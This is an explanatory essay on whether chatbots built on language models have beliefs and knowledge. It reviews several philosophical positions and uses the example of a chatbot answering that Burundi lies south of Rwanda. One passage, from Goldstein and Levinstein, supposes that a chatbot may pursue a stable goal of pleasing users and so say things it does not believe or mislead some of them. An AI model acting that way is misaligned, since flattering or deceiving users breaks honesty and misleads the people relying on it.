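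Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, quote Shanahan as an example of the view they oppose. Anyone who wants the most basic description, they argue, could equally call a model just a number cruncher, because the computer only does arithmetic on lists of numbers. Nobody is tempted to call it that, because developers shaped the arithmetic to predict words, which gives it that function. They argue that post-training likewise gives a model further functions, such as answering questions and giving advice.

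They compare two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children played with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds, so it became a toy. WD-40's makers designed it to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the makers don't seem to have changed the formula to make it lubricate better, so it remains a water displacer that happens to lubricate. Language models resemble Play-Doh because developers have reworked them for conversation.

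This is a good reason to say that a chatbot's function is to answer questions. However, a pocket calculator's function is to answer sums, and few people think it believes its answers. The comparison also makes a thing's function depend on its history, while Shanahan holds that the finished product matters more than how it was made. Two networks with identical weights could have different functions if their developers had different aims, but it is hard to see how one could have beliefs and the other not.

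Grzankowski, Downes and Forber's argument about explanation bears more directly on belief. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. The baseball model can identify good pitchers from the 1970s but gives poor advice on whisking eggs. Both models predict tokens, so explaining the difference requires mentioning what each has learned. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber draw a parallel with the "gene's-eye view" of evolution, on which natural selection acts only on genes. Critics replied that although organisms copy genes, the organisms themselves live, die and reproduce, so an account of genes alone leaves out much of what happens. Similarly, a model assembles its answers from tokens but has also learned how whole sentences and paragraphs fit together. The paper concludes only that language models are both next-token predictors and devices for mapping relations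 among tokens, which falls well short of showing that a model has a belief about Burundi.

### Whether prediction explains everything

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call the general pattern the "just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A van Gogh painting consists of pigments in oil, but it is also a work of art.

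A sceptic can try to repair the argument by adding the premise that prediction fully explains everything a language model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody knows how to establish this, for models or for brains. They also think the premise begs the question. If "everything a model does" includes understanding questions and changing its mind, the sceptic has conceded that models do these things, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed what the argument was supposed to prove.

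Their dilemma leaves out an option. A sceptic can describe what needs explaining in neutral terms, as the appearance of the words "Burundi is south of Rwanda" on a screen, and argue that prediction explains this without any belief. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues say that such an argument works only if accepting the explanation by prediction means rejecting the explanation by belief, and the explanation by prediction is the better of the two.

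They doubt that it meets either condition. A full account of a woman's nerve cells as she walks to the fridge doesn't normally lead anyone to deny that she believed there was beer in it. Anyone who thinks a lower-level explanation rules out belief in a language model must explain why it doesn't rule out belief in her. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* goes further and argues that on any level where a model is a token predictor, a person is a predictor of incoming sensations. That claim relies on a contested theory of the brain, but the point about levels of explanation holds without it.

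A simpler explanation is better only if it explains as much. "It predicts the next token" fits every possible output, so nobody can use it to forecast a particular one. In the Sally-Anne test, one character moves an object while another is away, and the test-taker must say where the absent character will look for it. A model that passes by keeping track of what people believe should also pass when researchers change the story, while one that passes by matching familiar patterns should often fail. Both hypotheses are compatible with next-token prediction, so knowing that a model predicts tokens doesn't help us choose between them.

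Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues allow that training can sometimes explain away a model's apparent mental states. Human writing is full of reports of conscious experience, which plausibly explains why models produce such reports whether or not they are conscious. Training is a weaker reason to deny that models have beliefs, because some philosophers use "belief" to mean roughly a state that stores a fact and applies it to new questions. Most people mean more by "pain" than a state that produces reports of pain. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues therefore favour a "modest inflationism", which provisionally allows talk of models' beliefs and knowledge but is much more cautious about consciousness.

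### What survives the clarification of 2024

These objections succeed against Shanahan's 2022 sentence taken alone. They are less damaging to the rest of his original argument, where prediction matters because it leaves a bare model unable to check a sentence against the world. The charge of fallacy does not apply to his later clarification, where he turns the argument into advice about words. He says that "belief" is a misleading word for what a simple chatbot has, and he does not infer this from the word "just". Shanahan cites Grzankowski, Downes and Forber when he describes the reading he rejects.

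The argument about explanation still applies. People have a reason to use the word "belief" if talk of beliefs lets them predict what a chatbot will do and talk of tokens doesn't. Shanahan accepts this for loose, everyday talk, so the remaining dispute is over how much more the full sense of the word requires.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues also treat people's readiness to attribute beliefs to chatbots as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, about what "belief" means. Biologists treated "plant" in a similar way when they ruled out kelp but looked for a natural group that included most of what people already called plants. This is a particular problem for a follower of Wittgenstein, who holds that a word's meaning depends heavily on how people use it. People may have first used "belief" for humans and animals and later extended it to other things. Shanahan can answer that people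 also say their phones think things, and that we can't tell from the words alone how seriously anyone means them.

### Evidence from a shared world

If prediction does not rule out belief, Shanahan's case depends on his requirement that a believer be able to revise its beliefs in light of evidence from the world. Cappelen and Dever first point out that many people have beliefs they are too dogmatic or biased to revise as they should. This misses the requirement as Shanahan wrote it, because he asks only for a general ability to revise beliefs, which dogmatic people still have. Someone who dismisses all evidence about vaccines will still stop believing there is milk in the fridge when she sees that it has run out. It is unclear whether a person who never changed her mind in response to anything would have beliefs.

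Cappelen and Dever also argue that chatbots do revise what they say. They told ChatGPT about a bag of 1,000 marbles, of which 999 were large and red and one was small and blue. ChatGPT put its confidence that a marble picked at random was red at 99.9%. When they added that the marble was small, it lowered the figure to 0%, as probability theory requires:

P(red | small) = P(small | red) × P(red) / P(small) = 0 × 0.999 / 0.001 = 0

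ChatGPT then said only that the marble was "highly likely" to be blue, which Cappelen and Dever attribute to undue caution. The exchange shows that a chatbot can take account of new information within a conversation. But ChatGPT would presumably have given the same answers if the bag had belonged to a fictional character such as Frodo Baggins, so the exchange doesn't show that it could tell a stipulation from evidence about the world.

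Cappelen and Dever reply that being told something is a way of encountering facts. Most people know the capital of Mongolia only because someone told them or they read it. Mongolia is one of the causes of what people write about it, so a model that learns from that writing is causally connected to the place. The connection is indirect, but so is a person's, which runs through the sense organs.

They admit that testimony fits pretraining badly. An untrained network understands no English, so nobody can tell it anything. They also say that a trained chatbot knows things that its training text didn't include and rejects some things that the text did include. They tentatively suggest that a model's inclination to continue a text one way rather than another might itself be evidence for the model, as a speaker's feeling that a sentence sounds right is evidence about grammar. One weakness of this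 comparison is that speakers' judgements help to determine what is grammatical in their language, while nobody's inclination to say "Burundi" affects which country lies south of Rwanda.

Cappelen and Dever raise the best reply on Shanahan's behalf, which is that a speaker needs independent ways to check its evidence. People who doubt their eyes can use touch, and people who doubt a friend can go and look, but a text-only chatbot can only receive more text. Cappelen and Dever answer that more testimony can settle doubts about earlier testimony. They add that nobody can get outside all their evidence to compare it with the world, because the result of any such check would be more evidence.

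They are right that nobody can do that, but a second source helps only if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Suppose two sources are each wrong one time in ten. If they err independently, both are wrong one time in a hundred, but if one copies the other, both are still wrong one time in ten. Texts on the same subject often copy each other, and a user who lies to a text-only chatbot about a pot of water can keep lying indefinitely.

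This shows that a text-only chatbot's beliefs, if it has any, may be poorly supported, but not that it has none. Someone who hears about a distant war from a single radio station may be badly informed, but she still has beliefs about the war. Shanahan could respond that she can at least check many other things, such as whether the radio is on. The accounts of belief disagree about whether a being that could never check anything would have beliefs.

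### The octopus and the externalists

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) challenge the claim that text connects a model with the world. They argue that a system that learns only from the form of language, such as marks on a page, cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey, which are about things outside language.

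Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies without ever having seen the things the messages are about. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk well enough. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it cannot connect the words with bears or sticks. Bender and Koller gave a similar request for help to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!"

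This has held up poorly as a prediction about behaviour, since chatbots now give usable advice on a huge range of practical problems. They also have far more information than the octopus, which had only overheard two people chatting, because their training text includes a great deal about bears and sticks. But Bender and Koller's point about meaning could still be right, because they hold that the replies make sense only because A interprets them.

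The main answer to them comes from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, such as the word's history. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate it with a student called Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a sentence that wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though his one substantive belief about Peano is true only of Gödel. He can do this because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about both. Ants whose tracks happened to spell out Luke's sentence would not have said anything, because they have no such link to Peano.

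A speaker therefore doesn't need to be able to pick out the thing a word stands for, an ability the octopus lacked. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model takes in words that already have a history of referring to things, and that this history may make the model's own words refer, even if the model has no access to it. They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer, because that depends on whether models count as members of the community.

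A further difficulty is whether language models can have the intention that naming may require. On the philosopher Saul Kripke's account, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. Millière and Buckner report one reply, that language models are designed to continue existing patterns of use and this design serves the same function as the intention. Another reply is that no intention is needed.

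Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that even a program much simpler than a language model can produce meaningful text if it copies long stretches of human writing. If a program instead picks single words at random and happens to form a sentence, that sentence has no meaning, just as one formed by wind in sand dunes would have none. They find it harder to explain how a chatbot can invent a name for something new, such as part of a picture it has just made out of keyboard characters, because the name has no earlier use from which to inherit a meaning. They suggest that the chatbot may have the intention needed to name something if attributing beliefs and intentions to it best explains its behaviour, which leads back to the question of whether language models have beliefs.

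Externalism about words removes one obstacle to thinking that models have beliefs, the idea that a system exposed only to text could not have a belief about Burundi because nothing in it could be about Burundi. But it doesn't show that models have beliefs. The words in Wikipedia refer to Burundi even though Wikipedia has no beliefs. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish between a model's words referring to something and the model itself referring to it, and Grindrod argues that a model's output can be meaningful even if the model has no mental states.

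Millière and Buckner describe a more far-reaching proposal, that post-training may give some internal states the function of representing the world because it favours states that contribute to factually accurate answers. If so, representing the world doesn't require a body or a camera, and having both is not enough.

### Systems that can go and look

Shanahan's requirement is hardest to meet for a chatbot that only exchanges text with a user. Many systems in 2026 can do more. A coding agent, for example, writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and corrects the program. The error message results from what the program did, so running code lets a system check calculations and software independently of what people have written. Web search gives it more testimony, though the pages may have copied one another. A camera lets it check some claims by looking at the things they describe.

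*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, describes their perception as producing a "belief" about their surroundings, which they must maintain and revise. Some of these agents choose what to observe next, record how uncertain a piece of information is and where it came from, and correct outdated entries. A separate step checks for evidence that an action achieved its goal. "Belief" is a technical term here for an estimate of how things are, so this usage doesn't settle the philosophical question. But the agents' abilities are close to those in Shanahan's example of the pot.

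| What Shanahan asks for | Text-only chatbot | Agent with search, code, camera and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from outside the training text | Only what the user types | Web pages, program results, images |
| Independent ways to check | None | Several, of different kinds |
| Revision in response to evidence | Within one conversation | Within a task, and later if it stores the result |
| Settling disagreements by shared standards | Can argue but cannot look | Can argue and show what it found |
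| Learning language by living among speakers | No | No, if its language model learned from text |

Whether the revision lasts is disputed. Even with web search, the chatbot that named France as world champions might find the right answer today and name France again in a new conversation tomorrow, because searching doesn't normally change its model's weights. Developers deal with this by giving agents software that saves notes and feeds them back to the model later.

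Such stores can contain errors. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, points out that a robot's stored records are claims about a physical world that changes on its own, so a note that the cup is on the table may be out of date. The survey covers one benchmark that tests household agents for such errors and another that tests for false memories. It found no benchmark that scores whether embodied agents check a stored belief before doing something irreversible.

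It is also unclear whether a new note in a model's memory is a new belief. The system can be said to have changed its beliefs if the model and its memory count as one system, since it now answers differently, but not if beliefs must be in the network itself, which has only read the note. Lasting change is probably not essential to belief, since people with severe amnesia, who cannot form new memories, still believe what they have just seen.

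Whether belief requires a body is just as controversial. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that intelligence requires a connection to some environment but not a body, because an agent in a purely digital environment could have that connection without one. If the same is true of belief, an agent that works on files and web pages could have beliefs too. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Goddu and colleagues, who deny that current models have genuine beliefs, and theorists who think human reasoning depends on having a body and a social life. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues reply to such arguments that cognitive scientists have not settled which mental states require a body, so a sceptic cannot just assume that belief does.

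Some philosophers would also ask whose purposes the checking serves. Millière and Buckner discuss an account by Patrick Butlin on which a system is an agent if it can learn to choose actions that help it achieve a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably qualify, but their designers usually set the goals. A robot looks into the pot because someone asked it to, while a thirsty person looks because she needs the water. Shanahan's 2022 requirement covers evidence and truth but not such needs, so anyone who thinks belief depends on having needs is adding a condition and has to defend it separately.

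## What different accounts of belief and knowledge say about chatbots

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which country lies south of Rwanda, and it answers Burundi. Philosophers' accounts of belief differ on what else must be true for this answer to express a belief. A program with a single stored sentence could give the same answer, so most accounts also consider what else the system would say and do, or what happens inside it.

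### Interpretationism

For an interpretationist, a system has beliefs if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* lists three criteria for such an explanation. It must predict accurately, apply in many circumstances that we can specify in advance, and make predictions that are easy to work out. The idea that an apple wants to fall does badly on the second criterion, because nobody can say independently when the apple will want to. The idea that a woman wants coffee does much better, since it predicts, for example, that she won't want more after drinking a lot but may want some tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but it does badly on the third criterion, because nobody could use it to work out when a friend will want coffee.

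If a chatbot believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda, it should also say that Rwanda is north of Burundi and object when a user's essay gets the two the wrong way round. We can predict this without inspecting the model's billions of weights. Lederman and Mahowald therefore think interpretationists can make a good case that language models have beliefs. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' remarks back into questions, doesn't have beliefs on this account, because we can predict its mistakes better from its simple rules than by attributing beliefs to it.

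A believer's actions also depend on its desires. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman that attributes to chatbots a desire to be helpful, honest and harmless, along with any goals the prompt specifies. A chatbot with these desires and the belief about Burundi would give the right answer. If the user asked for a wrong answer to put in a multiple-choice quiz, the same belief would lead it to name another country.

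Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think instability may be the most serious threat to explaining a chatbot's behavior by its beliefs and goals. A slight change in the wording of a question can make a chatbot behave very differently, so it is hard to see the chatbot as pursuing one goal based on one set of beliefs. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent, so that the chatbot playing chess with a user on Tuesday is not the one that wrote him a poem on Monday. Or the chatbot might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe.

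The second reply could make the hypothesis empty, because attributing beliefs predicts nothing if every answer counts as either expressing a belief or lying. The reply works only if someone can say in advance which users the chatbot will mislead, and about what.

A model can have beliefs even if some of its answers are false or inconsistent. In one of Lederman and Mahowald's examples, a model invents the claim that a historian called Lu teaches at Harvard. We can still predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. If its further answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, the hypothesis that it has beliefs would fail for Lu, and if its answers about everything were like that, it would have no beliefs at all. Burundi's location is a favourable case for the hypothesis because so many texts agree about it.

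An interpretationist can say that the chatbot has this belief without saying that it is conscious or especially intelligent. Lederman and Mahowald point out that many philosophers attribute beliefs to spiders and fish, which few people think are superintelligent.

### The library comparison and newly coined names

Interpretationists attribute beliefs to a system when doing so explains its behavior better than the alternatives, so a good rival explanation would weaken the case for belief. Alison Gopnik has proposed that language models are a "cultural technology" that passes on what people have written, like a library or a printing press. Lederman and Mahowald develop this into a view they call bibliotechnism, on which models have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

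On this view, the chatbot's sentence about Burundi has meaning in the way a photocopied page does, because its words come from human writing. Sentences that nobody has written before are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another from its data. The result "Plato was born in 1564" is false and may be new, but it has a meaning because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. They argue that language models similarly produce intelligible text because they were trained on intelligible text, and that they would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

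The library comparison can therefore explain the answer about Burundi, but it less easily explains names that a model makes up. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him before.

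If the chatbot has no intentions, the name must get its reference from a human's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that the reference comes from the people who rated answers in post-training, since models without post-training could probably do the task too. It can't always come from the developers, because they might have built the same model just to measure how probable sentences are. It doesn't seem to depend on the user either, because the name would still refer to Robespierre if a program had produced the prompt at random.

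They find it more promising to say that the reader supplies the reference, but readers can get information from things that have no linguistic meaning. If a frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and made it only on nights before rain, a listener could use it to forecast the weather, but the frog would not be using the English word.

The puzzle disappears if the chatbot intended "Marion Starlight" to name Robespierre, and Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that language models have beliefs and intentions. The evidence is modest because a defender of the library comparison can reply that the name only appears to refer to someone, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for that reply.

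### Representationalism

For a representationalist, the chatbot believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda only if it has an internal state that represents this and plays the right role in what the system does. Goldstein and Levinstein argue, mainly from experiments on networks' internal activity, that language models do represent the world. They are less sure that these representations play the right role. If a state produces "Burundi" when the question is worded one way but has no effect when it is worded another way, it doesn't guide behaviour as a belief should.

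Another objection is that a text-only chatbot can do nothing except write. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a person who did nothing but send messages all their life could still have beliefs and desires. They cite a study of chatbots in bargaining games. In one game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After playing the second role, an older version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers in the first, while a newer version's offers stayed the same.

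Coding agents provide stronger evidence, because they plan long jobs and change the plan when a test fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that users set the agents' goals, that each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and that post-training may produce a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. They conclude that the evidence about action is suggestive but not decisive. Their point about memory no longer applies to agents that store notes between sessions.

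They also discuss an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton that resembles Shanahan's requirement about revising beliefs. Helton argues that people ought to give up a belief when they meet strong evidence against it, and that they are only obliged to do what they can do. She concludes that a system has a belief only if it can revise that belief. A chatbot's weights stay fixed while people use it, so the information about Burundi stored there does not seem to count as a belief.

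Goldstein and Levinstein answer that the temporary activity in the network does change. If a user gives the chatbot persuasive evidence that the map is wrong, it may give a different answer for the rest of the conversation. They use the distinction between beliefs that are active in someone's thinking and beliefs that are only stored, like those of a person who is asleep. Helton's argument might allow the chatbot to have active beliefs but no stored ones. It would then be a strange believer, since most of people's beliefs are inactive at any given moment.

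Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to have an easier time settling the question than interpretationists, because researchers can examine every part of a network.

### Superficialism

In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel holds that a believer's internal workings matter only because of what they lead the believer to do and experience. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will tend to say so when asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted on seeing them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. On this view, having the belief just means having these dispositions, as being an extravert just means acting and feeling as extraverts do.

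Because feelings are on the list, a chatbot without conscious experience would be a borderline believer at best. Schwitzgebel doubts researchers will soon agree on whether machines are conscious, so he defines another state, "belief*", that doesn't require conscious experience. Its five conditions would apply to Burundi roughly as follows.

| Condition for belief* | What the chatbot would have to do |
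|---|---|
| It consistently says so when asked | Name Burundi however the user words the question |
| It often says so when the fact is relevant | Mention Burundi when planning a journey south from Rwanda |
| It rarely denies the fact or claims ignorance | Avoid naming Tanzania or saying that it has no idea |
| It draws obvious conclusions | Work out that Rwanda is north of Burundi |
| It stays stable unless new evidence appears | Keep to its answer when a user merely insists that it is wrong |

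Schwitzgebel thinks language models do not meet these conditions in general but come close enough for common knowledge, such as Paris being the capital of France, and probably for Burundi's location. In March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then counted along the row and correctly concluded that it was cobalt. He would not credit it with a belief* about this. Models have improved a lot since then, so his examples may be out of date, but the conditions do not depend on any particular model.

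Some philosophers object that superficialism is unscientific, because a science of belief should look for the structure underneath the behaviour. Schwitzgebel answers that this would produce a science only of human or mammalian belief. Suppose your friend Jordan acts, thinks and feels exactly as a believer does but has a very different internal structure. Schwitzgebel thinks you would find a word for what Jordan has in common with everyone else more useful than a word that left Jordan out.

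He expects people to talk in whatever way is convenient. If a nursing robot puts pills in a drawer, someone secretly moves them, and the robot goes to the drawer at pill time, people will naturally say it thinks the pills are there. He expects them to forget the asterisk, and the word "belief" may eventually change its meaning.

### Quasi-belief and the robot vacuum cleaner

David Chalmers also separates the question of whether it is useful to attribute beliefs to a system from whether the system really has them. In a 2025 paper quoted in DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, he introduces the term "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda if interpreting it that way makes sense of its behaviour and helps to predict it in a wide range of cases. Interpretationists say that this is enough for belief, while Chalmers leaves that open. The chatbot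 very probably has this quasi-belief, and a sceptic can accept that while still denying that it has beliefs.

Interpretationism may attribute beliefs and desires too easily. DeVita observes that one could explain a robot vacuum cleaner's behaviour by saying that it wants to survey the flat for dust, although it has no such desire. DeVita presents this as an objection to interpretationism, which seems to imply that the machine really does have the desire. Chalmers can accept that the vacuum cleaner has a quasi-desire, but then having quasi-beliefs does little to set a chatbot apart from simple machines.

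Lederman and Mahowald's criteria suggest the reply that talk of beliefs and desires can be more useful in one case than in another. A simple vacuum cleaner follows a few rules, such as turning when it meets a wall, and anyone who knows them can predict its route without mentioning desires. But nobody has a short list of rules that predicts what a chatbot will say about Burundi.

DeVita also calls explanations based on quasi-beliefs "hollow", because they use psychological terms without the thought or experience that normally goes with them. They might also miss what is distinctive about the internal states of AI systems. In the passages DeVita quotes, Chalmers claims only that quasi-beliefs can "play some of the key roles of beliefs and desires in explaining behavior".

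### From an ordinary observation to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever argue for much more than quasi-belief, and they don't start from a theory of belief. They start from what they take to be a plain observation, that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. Applied to Burundi, their argument runs as follows:

1. The chatbot understood the question about Rwanda and answered it correctly, as it does with many other questions about geography.
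2. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it.
3. Anything that knows something also believes it.
4. Answering is an action, and anything that acts has intentions and goals.
5. Anything that can choose answers and actions to suit its goals can reason.

They conclude that chatbots are "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agents". They don't claim that these links hold by definition. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, even though he might be innocent. In their view, thought experiments such as Bender and Koller's octopus show only that evidence of a mind can be misleading, which everyone already knew.

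The argument depends on its first step, and a sceptic will say that the chatbot only seems to understand. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are extremely good at telling which things have minds. If pressed, they would put the success rate well over 99%, because people hardly ever think a refrigerator has a mind or fail to notice that a colleague has one. ELIZA may have fooled some people briefly, but Cappelen and Dever think a longer conversation corrects such mistakes.

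DeVita doubts that this record carries over to AI. Our ability to read minds probably evolved for use on creatures with brains like ours, and a chatbot may trigger it by mistake. People also built up their record when only humans could hold a long conversation, so it was never tested against a convincing imitation.

Part of this objection is that we may be good at spotting people rather than minds in general. Cappelen and Dever anticipate this, and point out that we also attribute minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. But a story's author has usually told readers that such a creature has a mind, so they don't have to work it out.

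Their argument is more effective against someone who accepts that Claude answered a question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows the answer. Teachers infer what students know from their test answers, so this person has to explain why chatbots are different. A sceptic can avoid having to explain this by denying that the chatbot literally answered anything.

### Chatbot speech as make-believe

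*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) argues that the output of chatbots is literally meaningless. One reason it gives is that, on many theories, speakers communicate by making their intentions, beliefs or commitments known, and chatbots rarely have anything like these. Another is that words get their meaning from conventions, which chatbots can't follow because following a convention requires being able to do otherwise. Driving on the left is a convention because people could drive on the right, whereas a heart doesn't pump blood by convention because it has no alternative.

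Any such view must explain how people learn things from chatbots. Mallory uses the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which objects serve as props that guide what people imagine. A doll prompts a child to imagine a baby. An object needn't have been made as a prop to serve as one, so an actor can use a banana as a dagger. Make-believe can also convey facts. When someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we imagine a boot and learn where a real town is. Similarly, a user who imagines that the chatbot is telling her something can learn where Burundi is, even if the chatbot believes nothing.

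On this account, people who talk to chatbots need not be confused. ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it. He feared that such programs induced delusions in normal people. Mallory thinks it makes more sense to say that the secretary was imagining a conversation, which she could do while knowing that ELIZA was only a program.

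If Lederman and Mahowald are right that chatbots' output inherits its meaning from human writing, Mallory could give up the claim that the output is meaningless and still hold that chatbots have no beliefs.

Make-believe also does not explain why the chatbot's answer is correct. The remark about Crotone is useful because Italy is shaped like a boot. Similarly, something about the model must make it a good prop for learning geography. Mallory compares chatbots to scientific instruments but leaves a full account of their reliability to others.

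Fictionalism is compatible with some kinds of internal representation. Mallory notes that a parrot's brain may represent things even if the parrot's words mean nothing, and says the same of neural networks. A representationalist could therefore accept that chatbot speech is make-believe and still look for beliefs inside the model. Mallory also limits the theory to chatbots that existed at the time of writing and allows that later systems may have intentions.

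### A vocabulary without psychology

DeVita mainly objects that words such as "know" and "believe" attribute too much to chatbots. If a New Yorker tells a visitor that he knows the way to the Guggenheim Museum, he invites her to trust him to lead her there. She assumes he has the mental states that normally go with such a remark, and she is usually right. Saying that a chatbot "knows" something suggests that it has the psychology of a living creature. Philosophers also disagree about what belief is, so anyone who says that a machine has beliefs brings that disagreement into the study of AI.

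DeVita proposes describing these systems in terms of information instead. In a "K-state", a system takes a query, searches its information and returns a single correct answer. In a "B-state", it also gives a number between 0 and 1 for how certain it is, and in a "D-state", it ranks the possible answers by how well they serve some goal. A chatbot that returned only "Burundi" would be in a K-state. If it returned "Burundi" with a certainty of 0.9 and "Tanzania" with a certainty of 0.1 (invented figures), it would be in a B-state.

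These descriptions are neutral, but they may convey too little to replace talk of belief. A spreadsheet of countries and their neighbours could be in a K-state, so K-states are no harder to have than quasi-beliefs. Knowing that a chatbot is in a K-state also doesn't let us predict whether it will spot a mistake about Burundi in someone's essay. DeVita answers that the aim is to tie descriptions of AI systems to facts about how they work, as neuroscientists do for animals, and that the result may agree with talk of quasi-beliefs. Experimenters have yet to find out whether models contain such states, but the warning about misleading words doesn't depend on whether they do.

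### Whether a chatbot can know something

The chatbot's answer about Burundi is true, but on one view knowledge also requires good grounds, which Cappelen and Dever think chatbots often have. When someone asks ChatGPT whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk rock, it mentions the band's abrasive sound, its bleak lyrics and the groups it inspired, which looks like a justification. A chatbot can similarly support its answer about Burundi by describing the border.

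However, the reasons a chatbot gives may not be the reasons for its answer. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that a model's explanation of a mathematical result might play no part in how it reached that result. They treat the explanation as good evidence of reasoning, but not as proof. People also make up reasons after the fact, so this doesn't show that chatbots never have grounds for their answers. A chatbot that has just looked up a map on the web much more clearly has such grounds.

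Reliabilists require only a reliable process, and chatbots do better by this standard. But the verdict depends on how broadly we define the process. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 99 of 100 questions about neighbouring countries and 60 of 100 about neighbouring villages. It is 99% reliable about countries but only 79.5% reliable about both combined. The same network produced all the answers, and reliabilism alone doesn't determine which figure to use when judging whether the chatbot knows where Burundi is.

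A model can score well with a poor method. Lederman and Mahowald mention that models sometimes solve logic problems by picking up on accidental patterns in their training data. Such a model gets the right answers only on problems where those patterns hold.

Even a reliable process doesn't produce knowledge in the usual sense unless it produces beliefs. A possible exception to the rule that knowledge requires belief is a pupil who learned the dates of battles years ago and has forgotten learning them. She thinks she is guessing but gets nearly all of them right, so she arguably knows the dates without believing her answers. Her case gives only limited support to the idea that a chatbot might know where Burundi is without believing anything about it. She has plenty of other beliefs and once believed these dates too, so her case doesn't show that something with no beliefs at all could know anything.

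Even if knowing something requires believing it, that requirement alone doesn't settle whether chatbots know or believe anything. Cappelen and Dever infer from a chatbot's correct answers that it knows things, and from its knowledge that it has beliefs. Someone who is sure that chatbots have no beliefs can instead conclude that they know nothing, however well they answer.

### Who the believer would be

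"The chatbot" could refer to several things. Thousands of people may be using the same model at once, and computers in different places may handle successive parts of one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin discuss the following candidates for what has the belief, if anything does.

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The network's design and weights | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
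| Physical instance | The hardware running the model | One conversation can use many machines, and one machine can serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | The conversation may switch to another model |
| Thread | A series of virtual instances that continue one conversation | It may combine models with different internal states |
| Instance-persona | The part of a virtual instance in which one character is active | A new character starts out with access to the old one's states |
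| Model-persona | The mechanisms in a model that produce one character, in any conversation | No memories pass between conversations |

Chalmers favours the thread as the thing we talk to when we talk to a chatbot. Beckmann and Butlin report that he wants this thing to last through the conversation, to have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, and to be what processes our words. He rejects the model partly because it is an abstract object and doesn't change during a conversation. He also rejects a physical instance, because a conversation might run first in New York, then in Texas and then in California.

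Jonathan Birch asks which of these candidates could be conscious. He considers only the hardware and single runs of the network plausible, and rejects all the candidates that are supposed to last through a conversation. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights remain between one run and the next, which is too little to make a lasting individual. He calls the impression of talking to one a "persisting interlocutor illusion". If belief required such an individual, it would be hard to find anything that believed the answer about Burundi, since a single run produces just one token of that answer.

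Beckmann and Butlin reply that the transcript is not the only thing connecting the runs. As a model processes each token, it stores vectors that its attention mechanism uses later. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a text, these vectors give it 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to the earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this information resembles a plan. When Claude was asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", its internal activity represented "rabbit" before it began to write the line, which ended in that word.

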